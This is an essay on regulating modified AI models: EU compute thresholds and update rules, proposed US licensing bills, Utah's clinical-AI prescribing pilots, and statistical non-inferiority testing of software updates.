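The compute threshold is only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, while a model below the threshold may be general-purpose if it does many things well. The Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of compute.

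### Changes by the original provider

The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with its large pre-training run, the first stage, in which the model learns from a huge body of text or other data. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle. The law firm Orrick stresses in *EU Commission* (2025) that such development never creates a new model, even when the provider fine-tunes the model for a specialised use. The same applies to work that others do on the provider's behalf.

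EU law identifies a developer's model by the pre-training run it came from. Suppose a developer releases a model in June and trains it further in September, and it becomes much better at finding security holes in software. It is still legally the June model. If the developer instead repeats the pre-training run with the same data and methods, the result is a new model, even if it behaves almost exactly like the first. Version names make no difference, so a company could sell "version 4" and "version 5" as separate products although both are legally one model.

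This approach readily treats a modified model as the same model, but the provider must still keep the documentation up to date throughout the lifecycle and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. The September training would change what the provider has to write and test, but the provider wouldn't have to start again as though it had a different product.

### One third of the original compute

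The Commission calls companies that modify another company's model downstream modifiers. A modifier becomes the provider of a new model if it significantly changes the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the Commission judges this case by case, but generally presumes a significant change when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

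For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the rule of thumb implies that its developer trained it on about 17 trillion tokens. A customer who continues training all the parameters would have to use more than 5.6 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A company that fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of its own documents, a large collection for most companies, uses about 6 × 10^20 operations, which is less than a five-thousandth of the threshold.

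Developers often keep their training compute secret. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that substitute thresholds apply when a modifier can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

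The substitutes are usually stricter than the real thresholds. If the original model was trained with 10^26 operations, the real threshold is a third of that, 3.3 × 10^25, which is ten times the substitute. If it was trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and has no systemic risk, the real threshold is about 80 times the substitute. A modifier that plans a lot of training therefore has good reason to ask the developer how much compute the original took, though the developer may not want to say.

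The Commission requires a modifier that crosses the threshold to document only the modification, meaning the changes it made and the new training data it used. The original provider remains responsible for the original model, so both companies may have duties at once. This division is reasonable for paperwork but would work poorly for testing, because fine-tuning can affect abilities that the modifier didn't intend to change.

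The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind the courts. They describe how the Commission reads the Act and intends to enforce it, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and markets develop. In May 2026, its official page still listed them under their original date of 18 July 2025.

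### Companies that build on somebody else's model

The cases that Endal and colleagues collected fit the Commission's expectation that few modifiers will become providers. The IT company with the chatbot platform wondered whether selling bots built on GPT-4 under its own brand made it the provider of a general-purpose model. It concluded that it was not the model's provider, because it had written prompts and connected the bots to customers' documents but had not trained the model. It decided to keep technical documentation anyway.

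Unique AI, a Swiss company that sells AI agents to banks and insurers, reached a similar conclusion with the help of a law firm. Its agents carry out tasks such as investment research and checks on new clients. The company links prompts together, retrieves documents and lets the model query databases, but does not change the model's parameters. An agent that can search a bank's records can do things that the bare model can't, but the compute used for the modification is zero because no training has taken place.

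Endal and colleagues also point out that a company might have had to comply at once if it substantially modified an older model in autumn 2025, while the original provider had until August 2027. The company could then need information that the provider did not yet have to prepare.

Dean W. Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating developers, has drafted a statute with a much lower threshold than the Commission's. Anyone who fine-tunes a model, or otherwise substantially modifies its parameters, counts as the developer of the resulting model. A hospital that fine-tuned a language model on its discharge letters would therefore be a developer under Ball's definition, but almost certainly not a provider under the Commission's. Ball's rule makes it easy to tell who a model's developer is. It would be burdensome only if the law attached heavy duties to every developer, however small.

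### When a provider has to revise its model report

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains a second, more detailed set of EU rules for model updates. The Code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign it must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. Signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Before release, the company writes a model report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In the report, the company describes the model, the risks and the tests, and explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The company must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been materially undermined.

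One possible reason for an update is a material change in what the model can do or tends to do. Further training, new tools, or more computing power for each answer can cause such a change. A change in how people use the model can also require an update. So can a serious incident involving a similar model or a discovery that the original tests were unreliable, even if the model itself has not changed.

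If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before it releases the changed model. It must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed. Each update includes a log of what the company changed in the report and why.

In the earlier example, the model that learned to find security holes in September would still count as the June model, but its developer would probably need a new risk assessment before releasing the update. The Code is therefore much closer to a test of substantial modification than the lifecycle rule is. The developer still makes the initial judgement about what is material, but the AI Office can question that judgement later and has a regular occasion to do so when it receives the six-monthly reports.

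The Code lets a developer reuse some evidence from an earlier model by treating a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with that reference model for a particular risk. In general, the reference model must have passed the full risk assessment, and the developer must know enough about how it works. The new model must not create materially different ways for the harm to occur. It must score no higher than the reference on relevant tests of dangerous ability, apart from negligible differences, and have no known feature that would raise the risk. The developer can then skip some of the work, such as bringing in independent evaluators for that risk.

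Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and then makes a smaller, cheaper one for phones. If the small model scores lower on every test related to biological weapons, repeating an expensive study of that danger would add little. The company would still have to assess the risk of cyberattacks separately, because extra training on code might make the small model better at them. The company could seldom skip a study of a more powerful successor on these grounds, so most of the savings would come from models that need the least scrutiny.

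Small differences in scores could still add up over several generations if each model served as the reference for the next. Comparing every new model with the same reference would prevent this. Some aviation authorities proposed this approach for modified aircraft.

### What compute misses

Compute has practical advantages as a measure. It combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, and a company can estimate it before training begins. Two companies with the same hardware records should arrive at roughly the same figure. Tests of ability are harder to agree on, and with them a modifier could find out whether it had become a provider only after training.

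The European Commission acknowledges that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may take benchmarks into account in the future. Better training methods make the proxy less reliable. If a new method needs only a tenth of the compute to achieve the same result, a modifier could change a model as much as its entire original training did and still use far less than one third of the original compute.

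Endal and colleagues add that modifiers may struggle to estimate compute reliably without information from the original developer. If outside analysts put a model at 3 × 10^25 operations when the true figure is 10^25, the modifier will think it can use up to 10^25 operations, which is three times the real threshold. Compute is still useful for identifying companies with the means to build powerful models, but less useful for measuring how much a particular model has changed.

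Fine-tuning with little compute is the clearest problem. It can change a model's behaviour considerably, and may weaken its refusals to help with dangerous requests. Suppose somebody downloads a model with systemic risk and removes those refusals using a ten-thousandth of the compute used to train it. The model's general knowledge would hardly change, but its systemic risk might rise sharply.

The European Commission's basic test could cover this case, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough. Endal and colleagues emphasise that the threshold of one-third of the original compute is only indicative. But the Commission tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers "specifically when" a modification exceeds that threshold. A company that reads only the FAQ could reasonably conclude that modifications below the threshold never count. The Commission should correct that wording,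 and could add a short list of changes that count at any level of compute, starting with the deliberate removal of safeguards.

The one-third rule also becomes more permissive as the original model grows. A modification that takes 5 × 10^23 operations crosses the threshold for a model trained with 10^24, but is far below it for one trained with 10^25. A relative measure makes sense for judging how much of the finished model is the modifier's own work. It is a poor measure of danger, because it is more lenient towards modifications of larger models, which will often be able to do more harm.

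### Approval before release in the proposed MONITOR Act

Whether a model is new would matter more if a company needed permission to release it. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Congress has not passed the bill.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe one bill as a full licensing regime for advanced AI models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, independent verification organisations would carry them out, and developers would need approval before releasing a model. The government could block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They describe no rule for deciding when a modified model needs another approval.

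A licensing law would need a rule for when a modified model counts as a new one, and the European lifecycle rule would be a bad choice. It works in the EU because the provider has continuing duties and there is no approval that could extend to later models. Under a licensing law, one approval could cover every later model developed from the same pre-training run, however capable it became. Requiring approval for each new parameter file would be too strict, because it would delay even urgent fixes. The Code of Practice's triggers would be a better starting point, with an exception for urgent safety fixes and a power for the regulator to overrule a developer that calls a major change minor.

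The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, takes a lighter approach. Its July version would require frontier developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a "new or substantially modified" frontier model (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). This resembles the duty in SB 53, but with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. If a developer wrongly decided that a modification was not substantial, the public would miss a report, whereas the same mistake under the MONITOR Act could put a model on the market without the required approval.

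A third proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would have government evaluators test models inside the companies before both internal and public deployment. It would also let the government make developers set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the inputs to development. A limit on capability growth would apply whether the gain came from a new pre-training run, a better method or a week of fine-tuning, but someone would have to measure the model's capabilities before and after each change. The bill is still a discussion draft, and Hashim and colleagues report that most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law.

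## Licensing clinical AI like a human practitioner

Doctors, like general-purpose AI models, do far more tasks than any authority could approve one by one. American states therefore license the person. A candidate earns a medical degree, passes national examinations and works under supervision, and may then treat patients for decades without the state medical board approving each new skill. Some researchers want to license clinical AI in much the same way, which would mean certifying a competence rather than an artifact.

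The idea of licensing clinical AI like a human practitioner comes from *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, JAMA Internal Medicine, November 2025). Most of the AI tools that the FDA had cleared as medical devices by then did narrow tasks. According to a summary from Penn LDI, a University of Pennsylvania health policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, the paper argues that device rules work best for a tool with one manufacturer and one job, such as classifying lung lesions. A generative AI product may rest on one company's model, which a second company has fine-tuned and a third has extended with plug-ins, and it isn't clear which of them is accountable. Bressman and colleagues compare the situation to the late 19th century, when Americans worried about quack remedies and unevenly trained doctors.

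### An examination, a residency and a scope of practice

Under the proposal, an AI system would first take "AI national board examinations", technical tests of each competence it is meant to have. It would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited hospital. The licence would list the functions the system may perform, and the patients and degree of autonomy allowed for each. Each hospital's AI committee would decide which of these functions to permit, much as hospitals let a surgeon perform some operations but not others.

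A licensed clinical AI system would retake updated tests every year, and a board would review its clinical performance. The board could put the system on probation, demand a patch or extra safeguards, or suspend or revoke its licence. It would also keep a public database of disciplined models. When the system performed higher-risk functions under supervision, the clinician and the hospital would be liable for harm. Liability would shift to the developer as the system gained autonomy.

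Bressman and colleagues would ideally like a new federal board to oversee the licensing of clinical AI. The FDA could still assess systems before sale, so that developers don't have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

Kerstin Vokinger and co-authors draw on competency-based medical education, in which trainees advance when they show they can do a particular task, not after a fixed number of months. A supervisor might watch a junior doctor insert a chest drain, later stay within call, and eventually let her do it alone. She could still need close supervision for other tasks. Under the same approach, an AI system could be given independence one task at a time.

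Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a more specific plan in JAMA in April 2026. They want Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, to certify autonomous clinical AI against a performance standard that would bind the states. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman gave the example of a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its doctors. An AI system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. It would then treat a set number of patients at the centre while doctors reviewed its cases. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The licence would need renewal every year or two.

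Bressman and colleagues would give the developer a licence for the base model, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* from CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard. Bergman would instead license a model for a defined job in a particular setting, because he thinks the clinical risk arises where a system is deployed. He cites a sepsis-warning model from the records company Epic to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good performance on a hospital's own patients. This makes his version safer, but a model used in a thousand clinics might need a thousand supervised periods. The local committees in the Bressman plan would provide some of the same protection with fewer resources.

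### What an examination shows about a doctor

No examination covers everything a doctor does. The USMLE consists largely of multiple-choice questions and gives little direct evidence of how someone will handle a confused patient. A medical board can still rely on it because people who have the abilities that examiners test tend to have the ones they don't test. A candidate who knows why two drugs interact has usually learned it on a long course that also taught her to take a history, and her teachers on the wards have had years to notice gaps. The board also assumes, without testing, that she will give the same answer if someone rewords the question and that she won't invent a blood test result.

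In testing, validity is how well the evidence supports a conclusion drawn from a score. A score that is good evidence about one kind of candidate can be poor evidence about another. Language models acquire their abilities differently from medical students, so a model may pass an exam and then fail at a task that any doctor with the same score could do. Exam questions usually supply the relevant findings, so a model might choose the right drug in an exam but never ask a real patient about the kidney disease that makes the drug dangerous. Its training data may also have included the questions or close copies of them.

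Language models were already passing tests of USMLE-style questions in 2023, so Bergman's threshold probably excludes few of today's leading systems. The supervised period would have to reveal most of the remaining weaknesses. It is better suited to this than an exam because real patients bring problems that no examiner thought to include, although rare emergencies may not come up.

Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah, supported its application to the state with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations by video or phone. The company's chief executive co-wrote the study. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These are good results for urgent care, but renewing a prescription means deciding whether a patient can safely stay on a drug they already take. Although the study is relevant to that decision,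 it did not measure how well the AI makes it.

An examiner could test every function separately, and both plans move in this direction by limiting the licence to defined functions. But a licence is appealing because it is broad. If each function needs its own test, the licence becomes a list of tested tasks and starts to resemble the FDA's approval of a device for an intended use.

### Overnight replacement and many copies

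A doctor's skills may fade, but usually over years, so continuing education and an occasional assessment are enough. Annual retesting applies this timetable to AI. If a model passes the test in January and its developer replaces it in February, patients could spend eleven months with a system that nobody has examined.

A licence for AI would have to require an examination for each new version, with the annual test as a backstop. The written part would be quick, but the residency would take longer because it depends on how quickly patients arrive and doctors review their cases. The licensing board would have to decide which updates require a return to supervised practice, and regulators of aircraft and medical devices face the same problem of classifying changes.

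Licences also work for people because boards can punish them. A board can fine a doctor or end her career, and it reports disciplinary action to a national database. With AI, as with a machine pilot, the threat of punishment can influence only the company, and a company that loses the licence for one model can apply again with the next. A public database of disciplined models would have limited use unless it also identified their developers.

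Suspension is harder to use against a system with many copies. When a board suspends one doctor, her patients can often see a colleague. If hundreds of rural clinics relied on the same model, suspending it would take it away from all of them at once. A regulator might therefore hesitate even if the evidence of harm was strong.

Copies of a clinical AI model make the same mistakes, but their records can also be pooled. A doctor may see a particular drug reaction twice in her career, which is too rarely for anyone to judge how well she handles it. A model working in hundreds of clinics might encounter it every week, and the developer could correct an error in every copy at once. A board that collected this data could monitor an AI system more closely than it has ever been able to monitor doctors.

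### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried parts of this approach. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the agency that regulates a profession can agree to relax state rules for one company for up to 12 months, and the arrangement can be extended. The state signed such an agreement with Doctronic in October 2025, and Doctronic's service started in January 2026. The law firm Hooper Lundy, in *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, calls it the first programme in the country to authorise autonomous AI prescription renewals.

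A patient verifies her identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The AI checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in her health. It can approve a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or pass the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the AI can renew 191 drugs. They include antidepressants and anticlotting agents (Aaron and Robertson, 2026, *The First AI Drug Prescriber*) but no controlled substances.

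The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review by doctors. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every decision afterwards. After that, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

The state later changed the rule for leaving the first phase. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now leaves that phase separately, after 250 prescriptions within the group and the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 renewals, mostly of blood-pressure tablets, could have counted towards independence with anticlotting drugs. The new rule relies much less on competence with one kind of drug carrying over to another. The state also removed two medicines from the list: butalbital, used for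 headaches, and flecainide, used to control heart rhythm.

About three months after the launch, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the pilot was still in its first phase. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Where the AI and the supervising clinicians had disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that deliberately attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. After five months, clinicians had agreed with the AI's recommendation in most cases, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

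This is encouraging, but agreement is a weak measure when most requests are routine. If doctors would approve 97 of every 100 renewals, a program that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time without checking for drug interactions. A more useful measure would be how often the AI refuses requests that doctors would refuse. The state could calculate this from the first phase, in which doctors review every decision.

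The same problem affects a second pilot, in which the company Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. The thresholds are demanding, but a dangerous approval counts the same as an unnecessary refusal.

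### Doctors object

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April, complaining that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the fact. It strongly recommended suspending the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) records that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The department replied the next day, defending its vetting and safeguards. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

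The office has since started consulting the critics. It now meets regularly with a working group from the medical board to discuss proposals, and outside evaluators will vet new ones.

Utah says its agreements do not license AI companies to practise medicine. Each covers one named company, one described product and one set of tasks, and every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". But the Doctronic agreement waives enforcement of several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor who relies on the AI and acts only as the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but as long as everyone keeps to the agreement, a mistaken renewal may put nobody's professional licence at risk. The pilot therefore lacks much of the deterrent that makes human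 licensing work.

### Acne prescriptions and model updates

Utah added three pilots in October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists them as acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy. The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than prescription renewals because the AI diagnoses the patient and starts a new treatment. The AI may treat only mild cases, with creams and other topical medicines from an approved list.

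Bruce (2026) describes three stages of review in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. This resembles competency-based training, since the system gets less supervision as it builds a record.

It is unclear whether a new version of Nolla's model would restart these stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the rules for Nolla's services "solely as outlined in the Proposal" attached to it. All parties must sign any amendment to that proposal. Replacing the model would need their signatures if the proposal specifies the model, but Nolla might be able to change it without an amendment if the proposal specifies only the task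 and the safeguards.

The Doctronic agreement has no clause that restarts the reviews when the model changes, although the company's proposal includes plans to use clinical outcomes in the AI's training and regularly update its guidelines and safety settings. The model that treats the 2,000th patient may therefore differ from the one that doctors supervised at the start. Doctronic uses automated monitoring, including a language model that reviews every conversation, which could catch some new faults. The agreement also requires software integrity checks as part of its cybersecurity measures, but these do not tie the review phases to a particular version.

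The number of patients matters because serious errors may be rare. If an acne model made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be a 61% chance of seeing no such mistakes among the first 100 patients, and an 8% chance among the first 500. If Nolla then installed a new model, those 500 patients would be much weaker evidence about it, but doctors would be checking only a weekly sample. The state could require advance review of a smaller number of patients after each change of model, and exempt changes that can't affect a prescription, such as a new page layout.

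### Who should answer for the AI

A state licence might not be enough to put such a system on the market. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Penn LDI argues that Doctronic's system also meets the definition of a medical device under FDA guidance. The FDA had not commented publicly on the pilot when Penn LDI wrote. If it decided that the system was a device, Doctronic could need federal authorisation as well as the state's permission.

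The federal Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if it had both state authorisation and FDA approval, clearance or authorisation. The FDA's rules on device changes would presumably still apply, so an update could require the FDA to review the system again. The bill was still pending when Penn LDI discussed the Utah pilot in 2026. Unless it becomes law first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Bressman and colleagues themselves think that letting AI practise independently "may still be a stretch".

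Advocacy groups are also offering the states model laws. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, an association of mostly conservative state legislators, covers any technology that performs patient-specific work that would count as medical practice if a clinician did it. Because this definition depends on what the technology does, it would still apply if the underlying AI model changed. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would create a Board of Autonomous Clinical Practice, but the board would need a two-thirds majority to pass any rule that restricts what AI may do or limits entry to the market. That would make it difficult to tighten the rules when early signs of harm appear and the evidence is still disputed.

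Other critics reject the idea of licensing software. *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence* (Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, 2025), an editorial published alongside the original proposal, calls it a "clever thought experiment". CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, from an association of professional regulators, summarises an opinion piece proposing that the organisations that develop and deploy the AI be required to test its accuracy, disclose its limitations, provide human oversight, identify conflicts of interest and keep records, and that they be liable for foreseeable harm.

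Placing duties on organisations has the advantage that the organisation still exists after an update and has money and a reputation to lose. It also differs less from licensing than it seems to, because Bressman and colleagues would issue the licence to the developer and make the developer liable for the most autonomous uses. A licence requires somebody outside the company to decide whether the system may treat patients, and it defines a scope that a board can later reduce. Duties on organisations could leave both decisions to the company, which is risky if the FDA was right to conclude from its Pre-Cert pilot that a good appraisal of a company can't always replace a review of its product. Under either approach, somebody has to decide how long an accuracy test remains valid once the developer starts changing the model.

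## Testing whether a competence survives an update

When a regulator lets an approval continue through a software update, somebody has to check that the new version is good enough. The standard statistical test for this works well for a single update with plenty of data. It is much less reliable when updates follow one another quickly or the harm is rare, and it can't detect changes in behaviour that nobody thought to measure.

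### Proving that a new version is not much worse

Approving a new version whenever a test finds no significant difference from the old one can let a worse version through. Suppose the old classifier finds 90 of 100 brain bleeds and the new one finds 82 of another 100. The difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although missing eight more bleeds in every hundred would be serious. The fewer cases a developer tests, the more likely the test is to miss a real decline.

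China's device regulator, the NMPA, partly relies on this kind of comparison. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* explains that changes to the algorithm itself normally need a new submission, while retraining on new data needs one only if performance differs significantly, for better or worse, from that of the last registered version. It is sensible to base the rule on what the software does, but a manufacturer with a small test set is less likely to find a significant difference and trigger a review, unless the NMPA also sets a minimum size.

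A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Drug companies use it when giving patients a placebo would be unethical, so they have to compare a new drug with an established one. The procedure in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) carries over easily to software. The developer first sets a non-inferiority margin, M, the largest loss of performance that it will accept. The two hypotheses are then:

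- Null hypothesis: old sensitivity − new sensitivity ≥ M
- Alternative hypothesis: old sensitivity − new sensitivity < M

The developer has to assume that the loss is unacceptable until the data rule this out. It calculates a 95% confidence interval for the loss, and the new version passes only if the upper end is below the margin M. With a margin of 2 percentage points, an estimated loss of 0.5 points passes if the interval runs from −0.9 to 1.9, but fails if it runs from −1.5 to 2.5. A version that is exactly 2 points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing, which is the test's one-sided error rate.

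A new version can pass even if it is worse than the old one. If the interval for the loss runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, the new version is almost certainly inferior, but by less than the margin. Choosing the margin therefore means deciding how much harm to accept. The FDA distinguishes between an established drug's whole benefit over a placebo and the smaller part of that benefit that patients could acceptably lose. The same distinction is useful for software. If radiologists working alone promptly notice 85% of bleeds and the classifier raises this to 90%, a margin of 5 points could allow an update that removes the entire benefit.

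Two versions may also score alike because the test is too easy. If the test scans contain only large, obvious bleeds, both versions will find nearly all of them, and a loss of sensitivity to small bleeds will not show. The FDA warns about a similar problem in drug trials, where equal results can mean both drugs worked or neither did. It also warns against assuming the established drug still works as well as it did in earlier studies. Similarly, an old classifier may have become less accurate since hospitals replaced their scanners, so matching it would not be enough. A fixed minimum score, like those in the FDA's change plans, guards against this.

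### How many cases the test needs

Suppose both versions have a true sensitivity of 90%, and the margin is 2 points. The developer wants a one-sided error rate of 2.5% and an 80% chance of passing if the versions really are equally good. If it tests each version on a separate group of patients, the number of positive cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 3,530

In the normal distribution, 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% error and 0.84 to the 80% chance of passing. Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. The Norwegian mammography data contained about 8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, so each version would need about 440,000 examinations.

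Halving the margin to 1 point would quadruple the number of cases to about 14,100 per group. The test requires fewer cases if the new version is better than the old one. With the 2-point margin, about 1,500 cases per group are enough if the new version's true sensitivity is 91%.

Fleming (2008), in *Current issues in non-inferiority trials*, uses the same effect to argue that strict margins don't always require huge trials. In his example, a standard antibiotic cures 80% of patients and the company wants a 90% chance of passing. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a trial needs 672 patients if the new drug is equally good, but only 374 if it cures 3 points more. A margin of 15 points would reduce the trial to 300 patients even for an equally good drug, but a drug that was 10 points worse would then have an 18% chance of passing.

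Software developers can save many more cases by running both versions on the same ones. A scan that both versions classify correctly, or that both get wrong, does not help to separate them, so the uncertainty depends on how often they disagree. If they disagree on a fraction d of the positive cases and are equally good overall, the developer needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / 0.02²

In the Norwegian comparison, the versions disagreed on whether to give the top score to 69 of 737 screen-detected cancers, or 9.4%. At that rate, a paired test needs about 1,840 cancers, while a test with two separate groups needs 7,060. If the versions disagree on only 4% of cases, about 785 are enough, which is still more than many companies have. With 400 positive scans, a company could use a 2-point margin only if it expected the versions to disagree on about eight of them.

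Testing the old and new versions on the same inputs is straightforward when those inputs are stored images, but much harder when the system influences what happens next. If a new driving system brakes earlier than the old one did, the rest of the old recording no longer shows what the car would have encountered. Engineers can instead start both versions from the same situation in a realistic simulator.

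Comparisons in real clinics can also miss a difference when participants switch groups, because switching makes the groups more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants in a drug trial switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. The same could happen in a trial of two software versions if some clinics in the comparison group had already installed the update.

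### Small losses that add up

Suppose a developer releases ten updates, each 1.5 points less sensitive than the last. Every loss is within the 2-point margin, but together they reduce sensitivity from 90% to 75%. Drug researchers call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of "biocreep" with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard against which researchers test the next one.

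Ten such updates are unlikely to all pass, because with 3,530 cases per version, an update that is truly 1.5 points worse passes only about one time in ten. But a developer can produce many candidates and release the ones that pass. A bigger test would make each of these updates more likely to pass, because the loss is smaller than the margin and a more precise test is more likely to show that. With about 60,000 cases per version, the same update would pass four times out of five.

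Fleming's example is a series of drugs for patients with fever and a low white blood cell count, who may have a fungal infection. Doctors began using the first drug after trials with fewer than 100 patients. In a later trial, the first and second drugs each succeeded in 49% of patients. A third drug, voriconazole, succeeded in 23.7% of patients, compared with 30.1% for the second drug in the same trial. An FDA advisory committee found this evidence inadequate in 2001. If the agency had accepted a margin of 15 or 20 percentage points, voriconazole could have become the standard for judging a fourth drug that was even worse.

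Comparing every new version with a fixed reference prevents this. The second update in the series would be 3 points worse than the original, outside the 2-point margin, so the developer could not release it. *A victim of its own progress*, on trials of migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original trials of the reference drug against a placebo.

Comparing updates only with a fixed reference can miss a decline after a product has improved. If the original version had 90% sensitivity and later versions reach 95%, an update at 89% would still be close enough to the original to pass, although patients would get a product 6 percentage points less sensitive than before. Adding a comparison with the previous version does not fully solve this, because sensitivity could still fall from 95% to 89% in small steps. The developer should also compare each update with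 the best version it has released.

### Many updates and many chances of error

Even when each test is sound, testing many updates makes it more likely that one will pass when it should fail. Suppose a developer submits 20 updates that are all exactly 2 points worse than the reference, and tests each one on new data. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%.

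The simplest correction is to divide the permitted error among the tests, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With 20 tests, each gets an error rate of 0.125%, and the overall chance of a wrong approval is at most 2.5%. But each version then needs about 6,720 positive cases instead of 3,530, and the developer has to know in advance how many updates it will test.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019; published in Biometrics in 2021), Feng, Emerson and Simon used simulations to compare rules for approving updates automatically. An update to a simulated classifier was acceptable only if it was non-inferior on both sensitivity and specificity, with a margin of 5 points for each, and better on at least one.

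In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next, so the classifier gradually got worse on both. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then went through repeated periods of decline and recovery. In a third, the developer kept retraining the same kind of model on more data, which usually helped. The table gives the sensitivity under five of the rules.

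| Rule for approving an update | Final sensitivity, declining proposals | Final sensitivity, alternating proposals | Average sensitivity, retraining on more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never approve | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Always approve | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% |
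| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% |

Comparing each candidate only with the latest version allowed bio-creep when the proposals were getting worse. Comparing it only with the first version prevented bio-creep, but let the classifier lose earlier gains in the second simulation. The rule in the last row avoided both problems. It compares a candidate with the approved versions from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Its error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 within a moving window of 15 time steps.

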